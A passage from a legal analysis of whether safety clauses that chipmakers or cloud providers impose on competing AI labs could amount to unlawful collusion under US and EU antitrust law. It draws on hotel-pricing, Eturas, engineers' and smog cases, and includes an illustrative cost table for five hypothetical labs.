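| Competitors' confidential data | No allegation that Cendyn used it in a hotel's recommendations | Allegedly pooled to produce every hotel's recommendations |
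| Result | Dismissal upheld (August 2025) | Dismissal reversed (July 2026) |

The view that the two decisions do not conflict is more convincing. McKee disagreed with the Nevada trial judge, whose reasoning the New Jersey judge had followed, but the Ninth Circuit never reviewed that reasoning because the guests had dropped the claim. Bea also indicated that shared confidential data might have changed his mind. The courts do differ in tone. Bea saw the software as a tool for competing, whereas McKee began by describing how algorithms can help companies collude without ever communicating.

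### A discount cap with 100 minutes' notice

In the Lithuanian case, the hub, Eturas, told its customers in a message what it was going to do. Eturas licensed an online booking system to competing travel agencies, which used it to sell package tours on their own websites. Each agency's account had an internal mailbox. The licence gave Eturas no right to change an agency's prices. The EU Court of Justice set out the facts in its judgment of January 2016, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*.

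On 25 August 2009 the director of Eturas sent at least one agency an email headed "Vote", asking whether online discounts should fall from 4 per cent to between 1 and 3 per cent. Two days later, at 12.20 pm, Eturas used the internal mailbox to tell at least two agencies that it was capping online discounts at 3 per cent. It said it had considered the agencies' "statements, proposals and wishes" and that the cap would protect their commissions. From 2 pm, the system would automatically reduce any larger discount.

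An agency could still give a customer a discount of more than 3 per cent, but had to take extra technical steps. Eight agencies' websites then advertised discounts of 3 per cent.

In 2012 Lithuania's Competition Council found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in an unlawful arrangement from August 2009 to March 2010. It imposed fines totalling 5 million litas, but did not fine the agency that had reported the arrangement. The council considered the agencies responsible because each could assume that its competitors would also apply the cap and had not objected to it. It held Eturas responsible for helping them, although it did not compete in their market.

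Some agencies said they had never received or read the message, because the system brought in very little of their business. They had kept using it because there was no alternative and building their own would have cost too much. They also pointed out that they could still give individual customers loyalty discounts. Lithuania's Supreme Administrative Court doubted that it could punish companies for a message they might not have seen, and asked the EU court for guidance.

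### Knowledge, silence and distancing

The EU court considered separately what an agency knew and what it did afterwards. Because companies accused of breaking competition law are presumed innocent, a national court may not conclude that an agency knew of the cap just because Eturas had sent the message. It may presume knowledge if other objective and consistent evidence supports this, but it must give the agency a realistic chance to show otherwise. The agency could prove, for instance, that it had not received the message or had not looked at that part of the system until later.

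If an agency did know, a court may treat its silence as consent to the common plan. The agency then has several ways to show that it did not take part:

- It can publicly distance itself from the plan. Normally that means telling the other participants, but the agencies could not know who else had received the message, so a clear objection to Eturas could be enough.
- It can report the plan to the authorities.
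- It can produce other evidence, such as a record of consistently giving discounts above the cap.

If an agency was unaware of the message, its continued use of a system with a built-in cap did not prove consent without other evidence that it had silently accepted the plan.

Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) reported that the Lithuanian court applied this guidance later in 2016.

The court could reach this result because Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Companies engage in a concerted practice when they coordinate and then act on that coordination in the market. Direct or indirect contact may be enough if it influences a competitor's conduct or reveals what a company plans to do. Once the authorities prove the coordination, the court presumes that companies still active in the market took account of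 what they learned.

American law protects a silent company more than EU law does. A plaintiff must prove an agreement, and a company has no general duty to object when a supplier announces a rule for everyone. Bea wrote that even if every Las Vegas hotel had known its competitors were using Cendyn's software, a hotel's own decision to use it would not prove an agreement. In *Eturas*, a travel agency that knew of the platform's rule and stayed silent could bear the burden of proof.

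EU and US law differ less when a supplier invites its customers to act together. In *Interstate Circuit*, the Supreme Court found it enough that the distributors knew of such an invitation and took part. An agency that had voted for lower discounts and then applied the cap might well be liable in the United States too. The difference matters most for an agency that only read the message and kept using the system. The EU court might presume that it had joined, whereas an American court would look for evidence that it had accepted the cap because it expected the others to do the same.

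### Usage data, compliance scores and technical limits

Suppose a cloud provider's safety clause requires an outside review before a lab uses more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. The provider measures each lab's use to check compliance. If it uses each lab's measurements only to enforce that lab's contract, its position is much like Cendyn's in the Las Vegas case, where nobody alleged that one hotel's data affected another's prices. The risk would be much higher if the provider adjusted every lab's limit each month based on what all of them were doing, or let them see each other's figures.

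Compliance scores raise a similar problem. McKee treated Cendyn's scores as pressure on the hotels to follow Cendyn's recommendations, and did not mention any hotel seeing another's score. A supplier may need to know which labs comply, but if it also shows them each other's scores, it gives them regular proof that their competitors are keeping to the terms. The toy makers could get such proof only by complaining and asking for reassurance. A supplier can promise to enforce its terms uniformly, as Coca-Cola promised its distributors, without publishing scores.

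A technical limit can help either side in a lawsuit. The hotels' high rate of acceptance was informative because they could have rejected the prices. If a chip will not run a prohibited task, a lab's compliance is weak evidence that the lab agreed to anything. But each lab can also be sure that its competitors face the same restriction, so none has to monitor the others.

In such a case, much would depend on what the supplier and the labs had said before the limit took effect. A chipmaker that polled competing labs, then told them all that it was introducing a limit in response to their wishes, would create much the same evidence as Eturas did. The chipmaker would be safer deciding on the limit itself and explaining its own reasons.

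A lab that sells in Europe would have good reason to answer a notice like the one from Eturas. It could write to the supplier that it objected to any common plan and would decide for itself what to do. If it also wanted the safety rule, it could say that it accepted the rule for its own reasons, whatever its competitors did. Deliberately exceeding the limit would be a worse way to show independence, since it could breach the contract and might be dangerous. *Eturas* does not establish that such a letter would be enough, but the court did allow for other evidence. In an American case, a letter written at the time would also help show that the lab had made its own decision.

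### Why prices are different

All three cases concerned prices, which affected the evidence as well as the choice of legal rule. A hotel with empty rooms normally charges less, so a court wants to know why it did not. Labs aren't expected to drop safety tests when business is slow, and a lab may want the tests anyway to avoid accidents, lawsuits or the loss of customers. Its compliance with shared safety terms is therefore weaker evidence that it is relying on its competitors to comply too.

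The EU court also described the message from Eturas as concerning a common anticompetitive action, which is why silence was so risky. A supplier that told every lab to report serious accidents would not ordinarily be proposing such an action, so a lab that said nothing would have no unlawful plan to distance itself from. A notice limiting how many models labs could train, or when they could release them, would be harder to distinguish from a cap on discounts.

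A report about a safety failure may reveal little about a lab's commercial plans, but the size and timing of its training runs can reveal what it is about to sell and when, much as a hotel's bookings show how badly it needs guests. A supplier that passed such information between competing labs could not defend itself by saying it had collected the information for safety reasons.

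## Whether a safety purpose can justify an agreement among competitors

If a court found that competing AI labs had agreed with one another to accept a chipmaker's safety clause, it would still have to decide whether their agreement unreasonably restrained trade. The labs would presumably argue that the clause prevents serious harm. Whether a judge can consider that argument depends mostly on *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, a 1978 Supreme Court case about engineers' fees.

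Under the per se rule, the judge would not consider the safety purpose at all. For the rule of reason, the Supreme Court set out three steps in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018). The plaintiff first has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also benefits competition, and the plaintiff can reply that the defendants could have achieved the same benefits with less harm. The dispute over safety is about which benefits count at the second step.

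### The ban on competitive bidding

The National Society of Professional Engineers had 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consultants who designed things like bridges and factories for clients. Its 1964 code of ethics forbade them to give clients price information that could be used to compare engineers before choosing one. Clients were supposed to choose by reputation and negotiate the fee afterwards. If a client insisted on seeing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw.

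The government sued in 1972. The society admitted the facts but defended the ban as a safety measure. It said that an economical design takes more work than a wasteful one, so engineers under pressure to offer the lowest price would skimp on design. It also said that giving work to the lowest bidder, however incompetent, endangered the public. The trial judge ruled the ban illegal without deciding whether price competition had ever led to dangerous work.

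In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), Justice John Paul Stevens held for the U.S. Supreme Court that, even under the rule of reason, the trial judge did not need to decide whether the society's ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. The society argued that the ban made engineers less tempted to skimp on their work, which assumed that it kept fees up. The defence therefore confirmed that the ban harmed competition.

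Stevens also thought Congress had already settled the matter in the Sherman Act, which is based on the assumption that competition gives customers better and safer products as well as cheaper ones. That assumption may sometimes be wrong, but a judge cannot ask whether competition is good or bad for a particular industry. Stevens called the society's argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act."

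In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), Justice Stevens wrote that the danger of bad engineering did not change the antitrust analysis. Cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, and he thought an exception for dangerous products would practically repeal the Sherman Act. An industry that wants different rules has to ask Congress, which had already exempted farm cooperatives and insurers, among others.

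Five of the eight justices who took part joined this reasoning. Justices Blackmun and Rehnquist agreed that the ban was unlawful but thought Stevens had implied more than necessary about other ethical rules.

### What the engineers' case leaves open

Safety remains relevant under the ruling. Stevens rejected the argument that competitors should agree to compete less because competition itself is dangerous. He accepted that professional rules can improve competition and that such a rule could properly address deceptive bids. The society could ask the trial court to allow a narrower rule aimed at those bids.

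He also noted in a footnote that courts had upheld safety-related limits on how a product is sold if the limits did not harm competition and the seller's main purpose was to protect the public or avoid liability. He cited a 1970 decision in favour of Wella, which would not let a wholesaler sell Wella's professional hair products to the general public. But Wella was a single supplier setting its own terms, so the case gives less support to an agreement among competitors.

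Decisions that a firm makes alone were not at issue. An engineer could still refuse to quote a price before understanding the job, and a lab can likewise delay a model for as long as it wants.

Labs that had agreed on common safety tests could defend the agreement by arguing that the tests help customers compare models, but not by arguing that the labs needed protection from the pressure to release models early. The second argument is usually the main one made for a coordinated slowdown. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes researchers who describe a race to the bottom, in which all the labs would be better off cooperating but each thinks it is in its interest not to. The engineers in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* made much the same argument about competitive bidding.

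Nicholas Felstead, a legal researcher at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees some merit in the reply that frontier AI is different in kind because its risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the labs. The risk to bystanders isn't new, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. The scale of the possible harm is a better reason to distinguish the cases, but Stevens's reasoning gives a judge little room to act on it.

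The Supreme Court has not relaxed its position since. In 1986 it rejected a group of Indiana dentists' claim that they were protecting patients by jointly refusing to send X-rays to insurers. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), a case about payments to college athletes, the Court cited Stevens again and repeated that arguments about an industry's special characteristics should be made to Congress.

### The carmakers' joint work on smog

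The engineers said they had limited price competition for the sake of safety. American carmakers, by contrast, were accused of using joint work on pollution to avoid competing to make cleaner cars.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in what became known as the "smog conspiracy" case, according to the history website Pop History Dig. The government had encouraged the companies to cooperate on pollution, and they had agreed to share patents.

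TIME's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* described allegations that the carmakers had agreed to delay fitting a $5 to $10 device that fed unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. They fitted it to all their cars from the 1963 models onwards, but could allegedly have done so a year earlier. They had also allegedly claimed that putting new exhaust controls on all 1966 models was technologically impossible, and agreed to fit them only because outside companies had developed similar devices.

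If this was true, the carmakers had a clear motive, because one that moved first would have added to its own costs and shown regulators what the others could have done.

No court decided whether the allegation was true. A grand jury investigated for eighteen months and indicted nobody. The companies then negotiated a consent decree (a settlement that a judge turns into a binding order) without admitting liability. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved it in October 1969, in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n*. States and cities had asked to join the case, mostly hoping to force a trial or an admission that would help them claim treble damages, but the judge refused. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit dismissed the claims of 22 states and others, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

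The decree barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators, according to a summary published with the court's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). The court relaxed the decree in a *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which expressly allowed lawful joint research. The companies still could not agree to delay pollution controls or to restrict each other's decisions about when to install them.

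Chrysler had complained that the lawsuit would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. It had a point, since a ban on sharing confidential information can prevent useful research as well as agreements to delay. The 1982 version was probably the better rule, because it allowed the research and still prohibited those agreements.

If AI labs agreed to run a chipmaker's tests and no others, or to introduce a safeguard only on a common date, they could be doing what the carmakers allegedly did. No lab would gain an advantage by being safer than the rest. A clause that sets a minimum safety standard and leaves each lab free to exceed it is much easier to defend.

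### Safety standards, seals of approval and boycotts

Courts usually judge joint product standards under the rule of reason, because a standard can help buyers trust a product or make different companies' products work together. Congress wrote this approach into law for standards bodies in 2004. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, suggests exploring whether an outside auditor of AI models could count as such a body. That status would help the auditor more than the labs, because the statute's definition of a standards body excludes the body's participating companies.

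The main danger is that companies with something to sell will control the standard. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely adopted safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, and won by 394 votes to 390. Concern that burning plastic might give off toxic fumes had a scientific basis, but the Supreme Court refused to shield the leading steel company from liability. It thought private safety standards could benefit competition if they rested on objective expert judgment and the process kept companies with a financial stake from biasing the result.

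A standard threatens competition more when companies refuse to deal with anyone who fails to meet it. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a trade association of gas utilities and burner makers denied its seal of approval to a new burner, and the utilities then refused to supply gas for it. The manufacturer claimed that its burner was safer than approved models and that the tests were not objective. The Supreme Court allowed the manufacturer to proceed with its claim that the refusal was a per se unlawful boycott.

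The Court later narrowed the per se rule for boycotts in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985). A buying group of office-supply shops had expelled a member that it said had broken its rules. The Court sent the case back for analysis under the rule of reason. It explained that boycotts condemned per se generally deprive a competitor of something it needs, often involve dominant firms, and have no plausible efficiency benefit. Judge Wood found all these features in the Toys "R" Us case.

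### Caps on training and release dates

These precedents suggest that, of the main AI safety terms labs might agree on, a cap on training compute or a common release date carries the most legal risk, because it comes closest to a limit on output. The Supreme Court said in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984) that courts ordinarily condemn limits on output per se, as they do price-fixing. AI labs compete largely by releasing better models sooner, so a cap on training compute would restrict one of the main ways they compete.

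Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis from autumn 2026, distinguishes between labs agreeing to slow down and labs jointly funding safety research while each sets its own timetable. A court would view the second kind of agreement much more favorably.

One can reasonably argue that the rule of reason should apply even to a cap. Computing power is an input, and a lab that trains smaller models can still sell as much access to them as it likes, at any price. Courts also hesitate to use the per se rule for arrangements they have seldom seen. In the 1984 case itself, the Court declined to apply it to limits on televised college football, because teams need some common rules to have any games to sell.

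That might get the labs a fuller hearing, but they could still lose, as the college association did. They would have to identify a benefit to competition, and the better their evidence that the cap had slowed a dangerous race, the more their defence would resemble the engineers'.

Felstead's 2025 paper shows how much an agreement's design matters. It considers a proposal by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that a lab stop work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other labs then pause work on similar models.

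| Version | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure | Little concern, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | The labs sign a contract with each other | Considerable risk of per se condemnation |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab signs separately with one auditor and pauses if any lab's model fails | May work like an output limit, with some argument for the rule of reason |
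| Legal requirement | A law or regulation obliges the labs to pause | No violation |

The mutual auditor would be a hub. Each lab would have its own contract, but would promise in it to stop when a competitor's model failed. Plaintiffs usually struggle to find evidence connecting one spoke's conduct to another's, and here the contracts would provide it. A chipmaker would create the same problem by putting such a trigger in its safety clause, and could avoid it by requiring each lab to stop only when that lab's own model failed.

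### Bans on supplying labs that do not sign

Under *Colgate*, a chipmaker acting alone can generally refuse to sell to a lab that rejects its terms. The refusal looks like a boycott if the labs that have signed agree to demand it, or if several chip and cloud suppliers agree to refuse together. The Institute for Law & AI's *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* notes that courts usually condemn boycotts among competitors per se. *Radiant Burners* is an unfavorable precedent for such agreements, since an AI lab that can't get chips is in much the same position as a burner maker whose customers can't get gas.

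The labs could reply that a group may exclude firms that break reasonable rules. They would have a better case if an independent body ran an objective test that any lab could take, and if a rejected lab could appeal. But the Supreme Court did not extend its leniency towards the office-supply group to groups that control something essential. The argument is therefore weakest where the supplier is most important. It would be stronger if a rejected lab lost only a minor benefit, such as early access to a testing tool.

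### Incident reports, testing and misuse bans

Agreements to report accidents, test models or prevent misuse would probably come under the rule of reason, because they leave each lab free to decide what to build and when to sell it. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* (2026) distinguishes sharing incident reports and information about technical weaknesses from discussing capabilities, training investment and release timing, which are closer to the areas where labs compete. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, told the US antitrust agencies in 2026 that the rule of reason should ordinarily apply to coordination on standards and safety testing.

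Testing can still exclude competitors. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence whether a rival's model passes, and when. The steel conduit makers presented the same problem, and independent testers with published criteria would reduce it. If a lab has to wait three months for its results before releasing a model, the test also limits when the lab can release it.

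The antitrust risk of misuse bans varies even more. An agreement among labs not to sell a certain service is a collective refusal to supply it, which courts may condemn per se. But labs that agree not to help anyone build a biological weapon give up no lawful business, so their agreement restrains hardly any competition. A joint decision to stop offering AI companions, or to stop serving the armed forces, would close a real market, and a court could treat it much more harshly.

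### Whether the law already leaves enough room

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reported that OpenAI's top lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for one. OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. Antitrust officials were sceptical of the request. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the labs' request a ruse.

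Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also resisted an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards.

On the other side, Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) argues that fear of antitrust law already prevents useful work. It cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The forum's members were worried about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the outputs of another company's model. Meserole said that antitrust concerns had made them cautious about even discussing how to detect distillation, and that they had not discussed how to counter it at all. Felstead adds that a lab's lawyers must consider treble damages and state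 attorneys general, who are not bound by federal enforcement policy.

Much of the evidence that antitrust risk discourages safety cooperation comes from people who want legal protection. The Just Security article was written by people who helped develop a legislative proposal, and it accepts that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also limit cooperation. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models without an antitrust exemption. Still, Meserole described specific conversations that companies had avoided, and a company may reasonably avoid a conversation that is probably lawful if a lawsuit over it could last for years.

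The disagreement narrows when each kind of cooperation is considered separately. The sceptics are probably right that existing law allows labs to share test results and information about technical threats, though some lawyers remain nervous. Labs have much better reason to worry about agreements on the pace of development. One of the Chamber's experts thought that the engineers' case arguably prevents agencies and courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition.

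A bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026. It would protect cooperation on six kinds of serious AI risk, including biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI, and would cover coordinated delays in developing or releasing models. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address those risks. It would also have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay, which the department could still ask a court to stop. Unlike agency guidance, the Act would also protect companies from private lawsuits and state claims.

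## A chipmaker or cloud provider with one safety clause for every AI lab

Until Congress passes a law of that kind, any safety terms that a chipmaker or cloud provider puts in its contracts must comply with the ordinary antitrust rules. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, already has a few such terms. They require much less of an AI lab than outside testing before each release would, but they include most of the mechanisms a supplier would need to enforce a stricter clause.

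### Terms already in use

Nvidia's (2026) standard software licence has a clause headed "AI ethics". The licence covers much of the software that businesses run on Nvidia's chips, but not the chips themselves, and customers accept all its terms by using the software. The clause refers them to Nvidia's *Trustworthy AI* (2024), a page of two short paragraphs. One prohibits unlawful uses, such as illegal surveillance. The other only encourages customers to reduce bias, limit harm to others and explain a product's limitations. A lab that accepts these terms gives up little or nothing it was legally free to do.

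The enforcement terms are stricter. Customers must bind their own users to terms at least as protective (a flow-down clause) and help Nvidia investigate users who break them. The software may collect data to check compliance. Nvidia can audit a customer once a year, or more often after a breach, and can end the licence if the customer does not fix a serious breach within 30 days. Amazon, Microsoft and Google also have standard acceptable-use policies for their clouds, which mostly forbid illegal or harmful conduct.

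Nvidia has recently expanded its checks on where its chips are. In December 2025 it introduced a monitoring tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, which it described as an "opt-in, customer-installed service". According to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, the technology estimates a chip's location from how long its signals take to reach Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that some overseas cloud providers specialising in AI would have to use the tool to show the US Commerce Department which chips they had and where. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reported.

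Nvidia has also indicated that it will not sell to customers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report summarised in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*.

These are Nvidia's own decisions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes different requirements, which are set by law. Under a Commerce Department rule of November 2026, a supplier needs an export licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the buyer that a later change of use could require permission, and that the buyer must follow the department's guidance on checking its customers. The department also expects the supplier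 to keep records of those checks. Overseas data centres will therefore get much the same notice from every chip supplier, even if the suppliers have not conspired.

No law yet requires chipmakers to verify where their chips are. The Chip Security Act would, and in November the Senate was considering whether to add it to the annual defence bill, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Under the Act, chipmakers could use site inspections or sworn statements as well as signals from the chip. Nvidia seems to have gone beyond what current law requires by making some customers use its own tool.

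### How much the labs depend on their suppliers

*Competition in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Jackson and Hogg, 2025), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, cites an estimate that Nvidia has more than 80 per cent of the market for graphics processing units used in AI, the chips that most labs train their models on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than 60 per cent of the world's cloud computing market. Demand for chips often exceeds supply, so a chipmaker that cuts off one customer can quickly sell the chips to another. Monsanto had the same advantage when it threatened its distributors during a herbicide shortage.

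Some labs have alternatives to Nvidia. AMD, its closest competitor, has agreed to supply OpenAI. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own chips, though they have mostly offered them only through their own clouds. Google's AI developers could probably reject a clause that a start-up would have to accept. No single cloud provider has a market share like Nvidia's, so a lab's need for computing power would be a weaker explanation for accepting a burdensome clause from a cloud provider than from Nvidia.

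The biggest labs also negotiate their contracts. Jackson and Hogg mention Oracle's $300 billion deal to supply computing power to OpenAI, and Amazon's extra $4 billion investment in Anthropic in 2024, when Anthropic named Amazon's cloud its primary training partner. If the same unusual safety clause appeared in several contracts of that size, a court might want more explanation than it would for a form that customers accept without bargaining.

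### Five versions of one clause

No reported decision appears to deal with a safety clause that a chip or cloud supplier imposed on competing labs. *Compute and Antitrust* (Belfield, 2023) named agreements on hardware security as a subject for competition regulators but did not analyse them. The best guidance therefore comes from the cases about toys, books, syrup and hotel rooms.

The table starts with the clause from earlier sections, in which a chipmaker requires five labs to get outside tests before releasing any model above a certain size. The first four rows add one fact at a time. The last row changes what the clause requires, and a supplier could combine that change with any of the other rows.

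| What happens | Closest decisions | Would a court infer that the labs agreed with each other? |
|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker publishes the clause and applies it to every lab | *Colgate*, *Howard Hess* | Unlikely |
| It tells each lab which rivals have signed | *PepsiCo*, *Apple* | Possibly, if a lab would lose by signing alone |
| Labs sign only if their rivals do, and the chipmaker passes this on | *Toys "R" Us* | Likely |
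| The chipmaker relays complaints and compliance data between labs | *Toys "R" Us*, *Cornish-Adebiyi* | Likely, especially if the labs had signed conditionally |
| The clause limits the computing power a lab may use for training | *NCAA v. Board of Regents* | Depends on how the labs came to sign, but an agreement would be much harder to defend |

#### Publishing the clause

A published clause is the easiest to defend. Under *Colgate*, the chipmaker can refuse to sell to a lab that rejects the clause. Each lab will know that its rivals face the same clause. Any dealer who signed Dentsply's standard terms would have known this about its rivals too, as would the computer makers in *Dickson* that took similar licences from Microsoft.

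Nvidia's location requirement looks much like this. The company announced it publicly, gave its own reasons and did not say the cloud providers had asked for it. A plaintiff could still challenge the contracts themselves, for example if the required tests were so expensive that only the largest labs could afford them.

#### Telling labs who has signed

The risk rises somewhat when the chipmaker tells a lab what other labs have done, for example that three of its rivals have signed. Eddy Cue's updates to the publishers were likewise about their rivals, whereas Coca-Cola's assurances were only about its own conduct.

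Timing probably matters most. If the chipmaker publishes a list after every lab has signed, no lab can have relied on it when deciding. A call to a hesitant lab the day before the deadline is harder to explain, because its obvious purpose is to change the lab's mind. But the call matters much less if the lab was going to sign anyway.

#### Conditional signatures

The risk rises most when one lab says it will sign only if the others do, and the chipmaker relays that message to the others and brings back their answers. Judge Wood viewed the toy makers' promises to Toys "R" Us on those terms as a horizontal agreement. Each lab would then be relying on its competitors' promises instead of the chipmaker's policy.

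A lab's request for assurances is weaker evidence if the chipmaker refuses to give any and the lab signs the next day. There is then evidence of what the lab wanted, but not of any exchange with its rivals. The most damaging document would be a contract stating that the clause takes effect only when at least four of the five labs have signed, since it would be written evidence of the otherwise missing link between the labs.

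A lab might instead ask the chipmaker to promise to impose the clause on everyone. The two arrangements are commercially similar, because either way the lab expects its rivals to bear the same burden. Under *PepsiCo*, the chipmaker's promise is much safer, because the lab can enforce it only against the chipmaker and has no commitment from a competitor. But the distinction is fairly narrow and might not hold if all five labs had discussed the promise with each other before requesting it.

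#### Relaying complaints and telemetry

A chipmaker can listen when one lab complains that another has skipped its tests, just as Monsanto and Coca-Cola listened to their distributors' complaints. The conspiracy risk arises when the chipmaker tells the first lab what it found and did, because this assures one competitor that another is complying. Passing on this information can also turn contracts that the labs signed independently into parts of a common plan, like the licences in *Masonite*.

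Chip suppliers can learn far more than Toys "R" Us could. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence streams data to its servers on the chips' power, temperature, errors and how heavily they are being used. Nvidia says the program installed on customers' machines cannot change the machines' settings, and it has published the program's code so that customers can see what data is collected.

Shishene Jing, who worked on an FTC investigation into the AI industry, points out that a company supplying computing power can see when a lab trains its models and learn about their design and the lab's research priorities. Hasbro learned very little about Mattel's plans from a complaint about a Barbie doll in a warehouse club. But if a chipmaker tells one lab that another crossed the testing threshold in March, the first lab learns that a large new model is on the way.

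Some pooled data poses little risk. Nvidia collects anonymous fault data from all users of the tool to predict when chips will fail. This has an ordinary engineering purpose and reveals little about how a lab competes, unlike the current prices and bookings in *Cornish-Adebiyi*. Removing names would protect data about training runs much less, because with only five labs, their engineers could probably guess who was running the largest cluster. Location data sent to the Commerce Department for an audit raises less concern, provided that the department and the supplier keep it from competitors.

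#### Limiting training

If the clause caps the computing power a lab may use to train a model, any agreement among the labs starts to look like a limit on output. A cap also makes the chipmaker's motives less obvious, because chipmakers normally want labs to buy more chips. During a shortage, a cap may not reduce the chipmaker's sales, since other customers will buy the chips that the labs do not. If chips were plentiful, a court would ask why the company had restricted its own sales, and evidence that the labs had asked it to would be very damaging. The chipmaker might have acted out of real concern about safety, in which case its records should show that it decided on the cap before it consulted the labs.

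### What each lab would do on its own

Some invented figures show how the self-interest test, one of the plus factors, would apply to the testing clause. They are in millions of dollars a year.

| Lab | Cost if it accepts alone | Cost if all five accept | Private benefit | Loss if the chipmaker cuts it off | Its choice if it expects no rival to accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 60 | 900 | Accepts |
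| B | 200 | 40 | 30 | 2,000 | Accepts |
| C | 260 | 60 | 10 | 1,500 | Accepts |
| D | 300 | 60 | 20 | 200 | Refuses |
| E | 300 | 160 | 20 | 50 | Refuses |

Accepting alone costs more because a lab that waits for test results loses customers to rivals that do not. The private benefit is what the lab gains from the tests whatever its rivals do, through fewer accidents, say, or more trust from customers. A lab should accept alone if:

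cost of accepting alone − private benefit < loss from being cut off

Lab A sells mainly to hospitals and banks that want tested models. It gains 20 by accepting the clause and would accept even if the chipmaker had no power over it. Labs B and C dislike the clause but cannot manage without the chips. B accepts a net cost of 170 to avoid losing 2,000, and C accepts one of 250 to avoid losing 1,500. Each of the three can decide without knowing what the others are doing.

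Lab D can get other chips at a moderate price. If it expects to be the only lab to accept, it refuses, because it would bear a net cost of 280 to avoid a loss of 200. If all five labs accept, D's net cost falls to 40 and accepting becomes worthwhile. The film distributors in *Interstate Circuit* were in the same position. Lab E belongs to a company that designs its own chips. E refuses whether or not the others accept, because even if they all do, it would bear a net cost of 140 to avoid a loss of 50. If E signed, a court should ask what it had received in return.

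A plaintiff would therefore learn almost nothing from the signatures of A, B and C, and would concentrate on D's. But even D might have decided independently. Suppose its cost falls by 60 for each rival that accepts. If one rival accepts, D's net cost is 220, and it still refuses. If two accept, its net cost is 160, and it accepts. D knows that A's customers want tested models and that B and C depend on the chipmaker. These facts are public, so D can predict that all three will sign, and sign too without hearing from anyone.

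It would be lawful for D to rely on its own prediction, so the plaintiff would need evidence that D had not been confident enough to do so, such as an email asking the chipmaker who else was signing. It could also help the plaintiff if D signed first, before the others' decisions were known, because its prediction would then be a less convincing explanation.

#### Why dominance muddies the test

Now suppose that another chipmaker could serve A, B, C and D, so that being cut off would cost each of them only 120. A still accepts. B's cost falls by 40 for each rival that joins, so when only A has joined, B's net cost is 130 and it refuses. C and D also refuse, because their net costs are then 200 and 220.

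If A, B, C and D all accept together, the net costs of B, C and D fall to 50, 100 and 100. Each of those three now prefers to accept, but only because it is confident that the others will. Four signatures in this market would therefore be good evidence that the labs had exchanged assurances. When the chipmaker is dominant, four signatures are almost no evidence of that, because at least three of the labs would have signed without assurances.

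Customers may doubt a supplier's threat to cut them off even if it has a large market share. B would lose 2,000 only if the chipmaker carried out the threat. If B thinks the chance of that is 5 per cent, its expected loss is 100, which is less than the net cost of 170, so it refuses. It accepts alone only if it puts the chance above 8.5 per cent. Mattel and Hasbro had similar doubts about Toys "R" Us.

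TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia had not disclosed a penalty for cloud providers that fail to comply with its new measures. A provider that refuses might lose its chips or only receive a warning letter. In a lawsuit, the provider's own estimate of the consequences, written when it decided whether to comply, would be more useful than an economist's calculation years later.

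#### The same test for a cap

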